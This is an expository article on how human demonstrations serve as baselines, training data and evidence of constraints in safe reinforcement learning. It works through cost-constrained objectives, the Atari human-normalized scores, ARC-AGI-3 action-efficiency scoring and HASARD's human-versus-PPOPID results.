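# Human demonstrations as baselines and ground truth in safe reinforcement learning

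## Reward, cost and the uses of a human record

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies programs that learn a task by trial and error and must avoid doing harm, either during learning or afterwards. Researchers work with simulated robots and cars, video games and records of hospital treatment. Many of their experiments use a record of a person doing the task, such as playing the game, driving the simulated car or treating the patient. Researchers may use this record as a score for the program to beat, as training data, or as evidence of the task's rules.

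A human record shows both how much of the task the person completed and how much went wrong along the way. A courier who runs red lights delivers more parcels than one who waits, so anyone who claims that a program outperformed a human courier also has to report how many red lights each ran and how much running one matters.

### Return and cost

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent performs a task in a series of time steps. At each step the agent observes the state (for a car, its speed and position and the vehicles nearby) and takes an action, such as braking. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number the designers set up to be high when the task goes well. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its total reward is the return. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. Training adjusts the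 policy to raise the average return, and the result is the learned policy. People have policies in this sense too, but nobody can write them down. Researchers instead get a sample called a demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of situations and actions that a person produced while doing the task.

Nothing described so far stops an agent from earning its return dangerously, and subtracting a penalty for each accident may not stop it either. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and is fined for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind those tasks, add that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty corresponds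 to the safety they want. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too severe a penalty may keep the agent from learning anything.

The range of penalties that limit harm without stopping the agent from doing its task can be narrow. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained one algorithm with several penalty sizes in *HASARD*, a safe-learning benchmark built on the video game Doom. In one task, the agent should collect health items and avoid harmful ones. With a penalty of 0.1 per harmful item, it earned an average reward of 94.94 and collected 50.49 harmful items per episode. With a penalty of 1, the reward fell to 18.30 and the number of harmful items to 6.03. With a penalty of 2, they fell to 0.00 and 0.03, so the agent had almost stopped collecting anything.

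The usual alternative keeps the two totals apart. Cost is a count or sum of unsafe events, such as collisions, and it stays out of the reward. The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which asks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right].$$

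$r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, which vary with starting position and chance. (Many papers also discount later steps, so they count for less.) The cost limit, or budget, $d$ is the highest average cost per episode that a policy can have and still count as safe. In the car example, the designer now picks an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing the size of the fine, and training raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

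Keeping cost within a limit can greatly reduce return. On the 18 Safety Gym tasks with hazards, Ray and colleagues set the average return of a standard algorithm that ignores cost at 1.0. A version that adjusts its own penalty removed about 97% of the excess cost, but its return was only 0.24. A return is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the corresponding cost, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person.

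People choose the cost limit, and in benchmarks it need not reflect how much harm anyone would tolerate. A policy listed as "safe" in a results table is one whose cost stayed below such a limit. Tomilin and colleagues set their default limits by experiment, so that the tasks would be hard but leave some margin for error. *CRAX* (2026), a more recent benchmark, counts an algorithm as safe in a task if its cost is below 25.

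### A limit on the average and a ban

The CMDP formula constrains average cost. A limit of 2 allows a policy that causes two minor scrapes in every episode, but also one that has nine clean episodes and then one with a cost of 20. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, because some episodes may exceed the limit as long as others make up for it. A hard constraint sets the limit at the lowest possible cost, usually zero. Since cost cannot be negative, no episode can then make up for a violation in another, so a limit of 0 amounts to a ban on any violation.

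Some stricter rules still allow some cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write the constraint. Some require the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, with probability 1, and others require the cost to stay within a threshold at every step. Which one fits depends on the hazard. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the case of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Only the total energy matters, so the car can use more in one minute if it saves enough in the next. A speed limit must hold at every step, because driving slowly now does not make it acceptable to speed later.

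The form of the rule also affects how the trained policy behaves. Once an algorithm meets a cost budget, training against that budget does not push its cost any lower. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) instead trains toward a safety condition that must hold at every step, and reports near-zero cost. Two of the methods in its comparison, CAL and ALGD, train to keep expected cost below a budget.

A ban is hard to check against a human record because the record is short. A driver who has an accident in one episode out of four, on average, will still produce ten clean episodes in a row about one time in eighteen ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$) if the episodes are independent. A recorded cost of zero over ten episodes is evidence that the driver's expected cost is low, but it falls well short of showing that it is zero.

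### Four uses of a human record

The simplest use of a human record is as a baseline, which reports the reward and cost of one or more people as a standard for learned policies. Video game research often expresses programs' scores relative to a human baseline. The comparison assumes that people and programs faced the same task with the same controls, information, time to react and rules for counting cost. These conditions are hard to equalize. In HASARD, the person had all of Doom's controls while the agent had a reduced set, but the agent could act with steady precision while the person had to react in real time. Such differences can favor either side, and researchers can't remove their effects from the results afterwards.

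A human record can also be used as training data. Behavior cloning, the simplest method, is supervised training in which the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, without a reward or a cost. It assumes that the actions are worth copying, so it copies careless ones too. It also assumes that the record covers the situations the learner will meet. Liu and colleagues point out that this second assumption fails when a small prediction error takes the learner off the demonstrated path, into situations with fewer examples, where it makes larger errors. For example, if a driver never drifts toward the edge of the road, the record contains no examples of steering back.

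A third use of the human policy is as a reference that training keeps the learner close to, or requires it to match or exceed. *OSIL* (2026) uses roughly this type of mechanism. Its learner imitates recorded actions while also trying to lower an estimate of future cost, and the method automatically puts more weight on cost when the learner's actions are on average costlier than the recorded ones. The mechanism doesn't depend on who produced the record, so it could use a human one. This approach assumes that the reference is good enough to stay near. Staying close to an unsafe driver does not make the learner safe, and staying close to a safe but slow driver may hold it back.

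The most ambitious use treats the record as evidence of the true reward or constraint. Some rules are hard to write down. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where the proper gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) tries to recover such rules from demonstrations. In Liu and colleagues' grid-world illustration, an agent first computes the shortest path to a goal. The expert's recorded path goes around a region that the shortest path crosses, so the algorithm marks the region as forbidden and computes a new path, repeating this until its path matches the expert's.

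ICRL methods infer that going somewhere is forbidden because the expert did not go there, which requires demonstrations that are both safe and close to optimal. If the demonstrator speeds, the algorithm infers that speeding is allowed. If the demonstrator takes a detour out of habit, or because they never noticed the shortcut, the algorithm wrongly infers that the shortcut is forbidden. ICRL methods commonly model people as only approximately rational, which accounts for some random sloppiness, but a habit that appears in every demonstration still looks the same as a rule. The methods also need to know the reward in advance, because many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same behavior.

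One record may serve more than one of these roles. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses expert demonstrations both to train a policy and to get information about constraints that nobody has specified. An unsafe demonstration therefore trains the policy on unsafe behavior and gives false evidence about the constraints.

### What "expert" can mean

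Papers tend to call the demonstrator an expert, and the word covers three different properties.

A demonstrator is safe if their average cost is within the limit, so someone with an average cost of 5 is safe under a limit of 25 but unsafe under a limit of 0. A demonstrator is optimal among safe policies if no other policy within the limit has a higher return. A demonstrator is typical if they do the task about as people generally do it, and no amount of data from one person can establish that.

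A human demonstration can be safe, near-optimal or typical without having the other two properties. Someone who drives at walking pace may be safe, but is neither optimal nor typical. An ordinary commuter who drives slightly over the speed limit is typical, but is unsafe if the cost function counts speeding. Constraint inference requires demonstrations that are safe and near-optimal, but they need not be typical. A claim that a program has reached "human level" requires a comparison with a typical human, or at least a description of the humans used, and is not evidence of safety unless the cost is reported too.

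Optimality is the hardest property for researchers to check, because in most tasks nobody knows the best return a safe policy can earn. Tomilin and colleagues give this as their reason for including a human player. An algorithm that ignores cost gives a rough upper bound on reward, but that bound may be far above what is achievable within the cost limit. They also warn that their human player is probably suboptimal.

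If the person stayed within the cost limit and the agent has the same controls and information, the best safe return is at least as high as the person's, though how much higher is unknown. If the person exceeded the limit, their score doesn't provide this lower bound, because the extra return may have come from the extra cost. In either case, a safe policy may exceed the human score, and a policy can fall below it and still be acceptable.

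### A ranking example

Suppose a person and two learned policies do the same delivery task under the same conditions, over enough episodes for their averages to be reliable. In this invented example, the person averages a return of 10 and a cost of 0, policy A a return of 14 and a cost of 2, and policy B a return of 9 and a cost of 0.

Under a cost limit, policies that exceed the limit rank below all those that stay within it, and those within it are ranked by return. Ray and colleagues use the same rule for violations, and in CRAX the "win" goes to the algorithm with the highest reward among those below the cost threshold. Under a penalty, the score is the return minus the product of the penalty and the cost.

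| Rule | Human | Policy A | Policy B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0 | 10 | over the limit | 9 | Human, B, A |
| Limit of 2 | 10 | 14 | 9 | A, human, B |
| Penalty of 1 per unit of cost | 10 | 12 | 9 | A, human, B |
| Penalty of 3 per unit of cost | 10 | 8 | 9 | Human, B, A |

Policy A ranks first under two of the rules and last under the other two, although its behavior is the same under all four. It earns 4 more points than the person but incurs 2 more units of cost, so it ranks above the person only if a unit of cost is worth less than 2 points. More measurements of the person or the policy can't determine how many points a collision is worth.

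With a limit of 2, the person's clean record earns no credit, which may seem unfair. Ray and colleagues defend the principle on the grounds that safety requirements generally have a point beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and the limit is supposed to be set at that point. This defense depends on how well the limit is chosen, so it is weaker where the benchmark's designers picked the number to make the task challenging.

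Policy B loses to the person under all four rules. It earns less and is no safer, so no limit and no penalty can put it ahead. This relation is dominance. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on both return and cost and strictly better on at least one of them:

$$J_r(X) \ge J_r(Y) \quad \text{and} \quad J_c(X) \le J_c(Y), \quad \text{with at least one inequality strict.}$$

The person dominates B. Neither the person nor A dominates the other, which is why their order depends on the rule.

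Dominance is useful when the correct weight for harm is unknown. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) applies the idea to single demonstrations, measured on several features that should all be small. If a learner lands a simulated craft closer to the target than the demonstrator did, and with less rotation, its landing is acceptable under any cost function that defines what the demonstrator would accept, so there is no need to find out how the demonstrator weighs distance against rotation.

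Ray and colleagues define dominance a little differently. They compare agents that both satisfy the constraint, and they use the average cost over all of training instead of the finished policy's cost, because accidents during training also matter. This works for two algorithms with equal amounts of practice, but not for a comparison with a human driver, whose early mistakes happened years before the recording began. That comparison has to use only the cost of the finished policy on both sides.

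## Human scores in games: Atari and ARC-AGI-3

The practice of scoring programs against people, which HASARD's designers also follow, took hold in research on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at the AI company DeepMind trained a program on seven of these games. The program, DQN (deep Q-network), is a neural network that takes the last four screen images as input and estimates how much future reward each joystick action will bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers listed its average score beside the scores of random button-pressing and of "an expert human game player".

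### The Atari tester

Mnih and colleagues give few details about this player, whose score on each game is the median after about two hours of play. DeepMind described the conditions more fully in 2015, when it extended the experiment to 49 games. A professional games tester practiced each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the human score was their average. The tester used the same emulator (software that imitates the console) as the program, at the normal 60 frames per second, and could not pause, save or reload. The sound was off because DQN received no sound.

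Under these rules, the human and the agent played the same game with much the same information, but had very different amounts of practice. In the 2013 experiments, DQN trained on 10 million frames per game, or at least 46 hours of play at 60 frames per second. Having one tester play more episodes also doesn't make that person representative of human players.

### The human-normalized score

Atari scores are on wildly different scales. The 2013 player scored 31 points in Breakout and 28,010 in Seaquest, so averaging raw scores across games would be meaningless. DeepMind's solution was to rescale each game so that random play counts as 0% and the human score as 100%. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a summary of the 2015 work, gives the formula:

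$$\text{normalized score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In the shooting game Beam Rider, random play earned 354 points in 2013, DQN 4,092 and the person 7,456. DQN's normalized score is therefore $100 \times (4092 - 354)/(7456 - 354) \approx 53\%$, meaning that it covered about half the distance from random play to the person. The same calculation works for all seven games:

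| Game | Random | DQN | Human | DQN, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |

The last column has a mean of 143%, which suggests superhuman play, and a median of 53%, which suggests play about half as good as a person's. Both figures are correct, but Breakout alone accounts for more than half of the total behind the mean, which falls to 73% without it. The median depends only on the middle game, so it would stay at 53% even if DQN's Breakout score were ten times higher or its Seaquest score fell to the level of random play. The median is a better guide to whether DQN beats the person in most games, but the whole column is better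 still, since it shows that DQN wins three games and loses four.

The formula becomes unstable when the person barely beats random play, because the denominator is then close to zero. In DeepMind's 2015 results for Video Pinball, random play earned 16,257 points, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684, for a normalized score of 2,539%. If the tester had scored 1,000 points more, an improvement of less than 6%, DQN's normalized score would have been 1,295% for the same play. If the tester had only equaled random play, it would have been undefined. A huge percentage may therefore come from an excellent agent, a weak tester score, or both.

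### World records as the baseline

By 2018, programs were beating the human scores in most games. *Observe and Look Further* (2018), which describes an agent that learned partly from human demonstrations, reports scores above "an average human" in 40 of 42 games. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argued that such claims relied on comparisons with a weak player. They called the player behind the 2015 baseline a "beginner", although DeepMind had called the same person a professional.

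Their alternative baseline was the human world record, which they found for 58 of 61 games. On the usual scale, where DeepMind's tester scores 100%, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. When the record is set to 100% instead, Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and it beat the record in two games.

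Toromanoff and colleagues also proposed a common set of test rules called SABER. A quarter of the time, the emulator ignores the agent's action and repeats the previous one, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a fixed sequence. The agent has all 18 joystick actions in every game and receives no signal when it loses a life. Play continues until the game ends, five minutes pass without reward, or 100 hours have elapsed. The time limit matters because record holders played for hours, and because an agent that never dies in a game such as Atlantis scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Under SABER, Rainbow's median was 2.83%. The researchers' improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, reached 3.13% and beat the record in four games.

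Some of the gap comes from agents and people having different goals. Many agents, including DQN, train on clipped rewards, where every gain counts as 1 whatever its size. A strike in Bowling then earns the agent no more than knocking down a single pin, and Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes. People also start with everyday knowledge that the agent lacks, such as that ladders are for climbing and skulls signal danger.

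World records are also a flawed baseline. A record is the best game ever registered, by one of the best players, while the SABER score is an average over 100 consecutive episodes with a joystick that malfunctions a quarter of the time. A human expert's average under those conditions would also be well below the record. The records do show how far above DeepMind's tester people can score, which is enough to rule out calling Rainbow "superhuman", but they are no better than the tester's scores as an estimate of typical human play.

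Atari agents have since improved greatly, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the standard human baseline in all 57 games of the usual test set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) compares later agents on the usual scale, and the top agent still depends on whether they are ranked by mean or median. The agent with the highest mean, 9,621%, has a median of 1,146%, while the agent with the highest median, 1,933%, has a mean of 4,764%. *GDI* (2021) also scores agents against world records, and includes some that trained on more than 10 billion frames, or over five years of continuous play. These scores don't measure how quickly an agent learns compared with a person, who had two hours to learn.

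### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games designed to measure how quickly players learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on reasoning tasks, released it in March 2026. Shortly before the release, the foundation wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it hoped the scoring would allow the first "formal comparison of human and AI action efficiency".

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Unlike Atari games, these games wait for the player's move, so quick reactions give no advantage. Only moves count as actions. A model can reason between moves for any length of time, while a person has a time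 limit.

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. Let $h_l$ be the human reference, the number of actions a chosen person needed to finish level $l$, and $a_l$ the number the agent needed. The level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

and it is zero for a level that the agent doesn't finish. If the person needed 10 actions and the agent 20, the agent gets 25%. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) draws attention to what the square does to exploration: each aimless action an agent takes while working out the rules counts against it quadratically. The human reference comes from a first attempt too, however, so it also includes some exploring.

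For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent finishes the first $k$, the game score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

Later levels carry more weight. An agent that finishes four of five levels, using twice the reference number of actions on each, scores $\frac{10}{15} \times 25\% \approx 17\%$. Because of the first term in the formula, an agent cannot make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

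(The formula and the paper's explanation disagree slightly. Squaring the cap of 1.15 allows a level score of up to 132%, while the explanation gives 115% as the maximum. This affects how far a fast level can make up for a slow one, but no game score can exceed 100% either way.)

### Who sets the human reference

The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco, without selecting them for special skills. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Supervisors prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on one game and made them stop after 30. Each participant had one attempt at each game but could restart the current level.

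Players received the same bonus however many actions they used, so they had little financial reason to use fewer. The prompt that models received at launch also gave winning as the only goal. This made the conditions similar for people and models, but people who knew the scoring rule might have set a stricter baseline.

Ten people tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished by number of actions and uses the upper median as the reference. When four or five people finished, this is the third-best player. The reference for a whole game may therefore combine the action counts of several people, none of whom matched it on every level.

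The ARC-AGI-3 human baseline is a median of only the players who succeeded. If four out of ten players finished a level, the baseline is the median of those four, even though most players failed. The ARC Prize Foundation also excluded sessions in which participants rushed through games with little effort. This is defensible, since such sessions reveal little about ability, but it moves the baseline further from the average member of the public who took part.

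The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games partly reflects how the games were selected. A game could enter the benchmark if at least two of its ten players completed every level, and in many games six or more did. Games that people found too hard went back to their developers. The claim also doesn't mean that one person could solve them all.

### One model, two scores

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later, in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The foundation keeps these games for its own tests.

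A harness is the software that passes the game's images to a model, sends the model's moves back to the game and controls what earlier information remains available. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories to fit in the model's input. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these two features in July. With both enabled, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

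The harness can matter more than how much the model reasons. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which had appeared in its own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% there.

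Both figures for Astra are defensible. The Standard harness suits comparisons between models, since every company's model plays under the same arrangement. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparisons with people, because the players in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier and didn't have to rely on written notes. However, a harness can supply a strategy as well as a memory. *ARC-AGI-3* describes early tests in which a harness that university researchers had built for a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter is less open to this objection because its features are general. Still, the 99.9% score was achieved by Astra together with OpenAI's memory system, and a claim about how it compares with people should name both.

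In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" because it beat the human reference on 96% of levels. He is presumably referring to the adapter run, since an agent that did this on 96% of all levels would score far above the Standard result of 62.7%. The Standard result is harder to translate into human terms, because an agent could get the same score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the reference, or by matching the reference in just under two thirds of the games and finishing nothing in the rest.

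Scores on the 25 public games are not comparable with Astra's, because the foundation considers these games easier and doesn't accept results on them as evidence of progress toward general intelligence. *Schema* (2026) uses the public games because the others are not available for general academic research.

### What to report about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in the documents that accompany general AI models, lists what a report on a human baseline should contain. The list includes the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had during the test, and how their test differed from the model's. If the human score is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's, the report should justify the choice. If there is no human baseline, it should explain why.

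The questions on the list also apply to reinforcement learning, though they were not written for it. The 2013 Atari paper compares a person's median score with DQN's mean score without giving a reason, and describes the person in three words. The ARC-AGI-3 paper answers most of the questions in detail.

Any such list should include the uncertainty in the human score, because a small sample can change the result a lot. Suppose five people finish an ARC-AGI-3 level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 60 actions. The reference is the median, 30, and an agent that needs 45 actions scores 44%. If another five people had a median of 45, the same agent would score 100%. Averaging over many levels reduces this error unless it runs in the same direction on most of them, as it would if people who volunteer for paid game testing are better at games than most people.

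Even a perfect report of this kind would leave out half of what safe reinforcement learning needs, because neither benchmark records cost separately from reward. An Atari agent that loses a life is penalized only by the points it then fails to earn. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the action count to account for risk, on the grounds that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards, but a shorter route can be more dangerous. Some ARC-AGI-3 levels give the player three lives, and two players who finish such a level in 30 actions get the same score even if one of them lost two lives.

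## A human player with a cost budget: HASARD

Unlike Atari and ARC-AGI-3, HASARD, the Doom benchmark from the earlier penalty example, tracks cost separately from reward. Its software returns both at every step, and its human baseline has a figure for each.

### Six tasks and what adds cost

Tomilin and colleagues built six tasks with three difficulty levels each, which makes 18 environments. The agent sees the game from its character's point of view, in an image of 128 by 72 pixels. Each task has one reward, one cost and a default budget:

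| Task | Aim | What adds cost | Default budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Deliver weapons | Carrying too much | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | Collect items | Walking on lava | 50 |
| Precipice Plunge | Descend a cave | Fall damage | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | Collect health items | Picking up harmful items | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | Eliminate enemies | Harming neutral characters | 5 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Detonate barrels | Harming neutral characters or oneself | 5 |

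Each task's budget is in its own units, so a cost of 5 in Remedy Rush is not necessarily milder than a cost of 50 in the lava task.

In Precipice Plunge, the agent earns reward by descending a cave. Falls add cost, and longer falls add more. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost here, learns to leap straight down and averages a cost of about 476 per episode on Level 1. Algorithms that account for cost can learn to follow the winding path instead.

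In Armament Burden, the agent picks up weapons around the map and carries them back to the zone where it started. Carrying more than its capacity adds cost and slows the agent down, so overloading can also reduce the reward. Level 2 adds obstacles that hide the weapons and the delivery zone. Level 3 adds worthless items that weigh the agent down and acid pits that add a high cost if it falls in.

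### An agent that spends its budget

The human's opponent is PPOPID, which Tomilin and colleagues consider the most effective of the six algorithms they tested. It trains on the reward minus a fine for each unit of cost, and a feedback controller, like the one in a thermostat or a car's cruise control, keeps adjusting the fine. Leaving out some details, the fine $\lambda_k$ after training round $k$ is

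$$\lambda_k = \max\left(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{i \le k} e_i + K_D\,(J_{c,k} - J_{c,k-1})\right), \qquad e_k = J_{c,k} - d,$$

where $J_{c,k}$ is the average cost in that round, $d$ is the budget, and the three $K$ values are constants that the researchers choose. If the budget is 50 and the agent's cost is 70, the error $e_k$ is 20. The first term raises the fine in proportion to that error. The second adds up the errors of all rounds so far, so the fine keeps growing while the excess lasts. The third raises the fine when cost is climbing, before much excess has built up.

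PPOLag, a simpler method in the same comparison, uses only the accumulated error. It tends to react late and then overcorrect, and its cost fluctuates around the budget.

The controller also lowers the penalty when cost is below the budget, because the error is then negative. This lets the agent take more risks for more reward, so PPOPID's cost usually settles close to the budget. An average cost of 49.79 under a limit of 50 means that the controller is working as intended, but it doesn't show how safely the agent could have played under a tighter limit.

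### The scores

For the baseline, a human player completed 10 episodes in each environment, and Tomilin and colleagues averaged the reward and the cost. They modeled this on the Atari baseline and describe the player about as briefly as it was described there. They call the player an expert but warn that the baseline is probably suboptimal. PPOPID's figures are averages over five training runs of 500 million steps each. At Doom's 35 steps per second, each run equals at least 165 days of continuous play.

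These are the results for half of the environments:

| Task and level | Budget | Human reward | Human cost | PPOPID reward | PPOPID cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden, 1 | 50 | 18.60 | 42.83 | 8.99 | 49.79 |
| Precipice Plunge, 1 | 50 | 243.09 | 46.88 | 231.53 | 43.91 |
| Remedy Rush, 1 | 5 | 51.04 | 5.65 | 38.19 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage, 1 | 5 | 42.33 | 4.11 | 43.27 | 5.03 |
| Collateral Damage, 2 | 5 | 17.34 | 3.10 | 27.23 | 5.12 |
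| Volcanic Venture, 3 | 50 | 35.27 | 49.81 | 25.80 | 49.02 |
| Precipice Plunge, 3 | 50 | 104.62 | 21.54 | 54.02 | 49.57 |
| Remedy Rush, 3 | 5 | 36.91 | 4.22 | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| Detonator's Dilemma, 3 | 5 | 37.10 | 4.08 | 20.49 | 4.87 |

In Level 1 Armament Burden, the human earned about twice PPOPID's reward at a lower cost. The human therefore dominates PPOPID there, and no choice of cost limit or penalty could put PPOPID ahead. The human dominates PPOPID in 12 of the 18 environments, and PPOPID doesn't dominate the human in any of the 18.

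In the other six environments, whether the human or PPOPID did better depends on how much weight a unit of cost is given. In Level 2 Collateral Damage, PPOPID earned 9.89 more points than the human but incurred 2.02 more units of cost, so it did better only if a unit of cost is worth less than about 4.9 points. In Level 1 Remedy Rush, the human earned 12.85 more points and incurred 0.75 more units of cost, so PPOPID did better only if a unit of cost is worth more than about 17 points.

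The human's cost in Level 1 Remedy Rush, 5.65, is also over the budget of 5. Under the usual ranking rule, PPOPID wins this environment despite its lower reward. But PPOPID is itself slightly over budget in half of the 18 environments, including the two Collateral Damage levels where it outscores the human. Tomilin and colleagues still write that it consistently meets the constraints, so they evidently tolerate a small excess. The ranking depends on how much excess is allowed. With no tolerance, the human ranks first everywhere except Level 1 Remedy Rush. A tolerance of 5% is just enough for all of PPOPID's results to count as within budget, and PPOPID then also wins Collateral Damage on Levels 1 and 2. With a tolerance of 13%, the human's result in Level 1 Remedy Rush counts too, and the human ranks first there because of the higher reward.

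The human results are also evidence against treating the reward of plain PPO, which ignores safety, as an upper bound. The human earned more reward than PPO in seven environments. In Level 1 Armament Burden, PPO earned 9.68, about half the human's reward, despite incurring a cost of 109.30.

(The human scores are not comparable with the rewards in the penalty experiment described earlier, which come from separate runs that don't match the main results. With a penalty of 1 in Remedy Rush, the same algorithm earned 28.21 in the main results instead of 18.30.)

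### How the human used the budget

HASARD's one-line task descriptions allow no unsafe events. In Precipice Plunge, for example, the player should descend without fall damage. The human player took a lot of fall damage there, with a cost of 46.88 on Level 1. In 12 of the 18 environments, the human used more than 80% of the cost budget.

Descending the cave does not require a cost as high as the human's. PPOCost, a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate, earned a reward of 237.72 on Level 1 with a cost of 0.69, or 98% of the human's reward for about 1.5% of the human's cost. The human still ranks first under the default budget of 50, because cost doesn't affect the ranking as long as it is below the limit. With a budget of 10, PPOCost would rank first and the human's score would not count.

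The player may have deliberately used almost all of the budget. In Level 3, the human's cost was 49.81 in Volcanic Venture and 4.99 in Collateral Damage, just under the limits of 50 and 5, as a player who knew the limits might intend. But in Level 2 Remedy Rush, where the limit was also 5, the cost was only 1.22. Tomilin and colleagues don't report whether the player knew the budget or could see the cost adding up. If the player knew the budget, the scores show how well a person can play within it. If not, the costs came from ordinary mistakes and habits, and staying below the limit was partly luck.

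Either way, the human's descents in Precipice Plunge can serve as a baseline for a limit of 50. But they would be poor data for training a program that should not fall, and poor evidence of a rule against falling.

HASARD also has a version with hard constraints, where the budget is 0. In some tasks the first violation ends the episode, while in Armament Burden an overloaded agent drops all its weapons. Most of the safe-learning results in this version are poor. PPOLag's reward on Level 1 was 0.01 in both Armament Burden and Remedy Rush, because it had learned to stand still. Precipice Plunge was the exception, with a reward of 194.4 and a cost of 0.65. The published human baseline covers only the version with a nonzero budget. A human score would be especially useful under hard constraints, because it could show whether the other tasks are feasible without any violation or whether the algorithms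 are too conservative.

### Different controls, different reflexes

The human player had Doom's full controls, with 864 key combinations and continuous mouse aiming, while PPOPID had a simplified set of 6 to 54 actions, depending on the task. The full set is better in principle. For example, a player with a sidestep key can step left immediately, while an agent without one has to turn left, walk forward and turn right again.

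The larger action set makes learning harder. When Tomilin and colleagues gave PPOLag the full controls on Level 1, its reward fell in every task, from 7.51 to 4.97 in Armament Burden and from 147.24 to 40.84 in Precipice Plunge. Its cost also went well over the budget in Precipice Plunge and Remedy Rush. They chose the simplified controls for the human comparison because these show the agent at its best. If the agent had also used the full controls, the gap would probably have been wider.

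This defense is reasonable if the purpose is to show that algorithms can still improve a great deal. It is weaker if the purpose is to estimate the best safe score, since PPOPID may have been unable to earn some of the human's reward with its simplified controls. When Tomilin and colleagues tested the full controls, they restricted movement in Collateral Damage and acceleration in Armament Burden to keep the comparison with the simplified controls fair. They mention no such restriction for the human. If the person could run while PPOPID had to walk, speed explains part of the twofold difference in Armament Burden.

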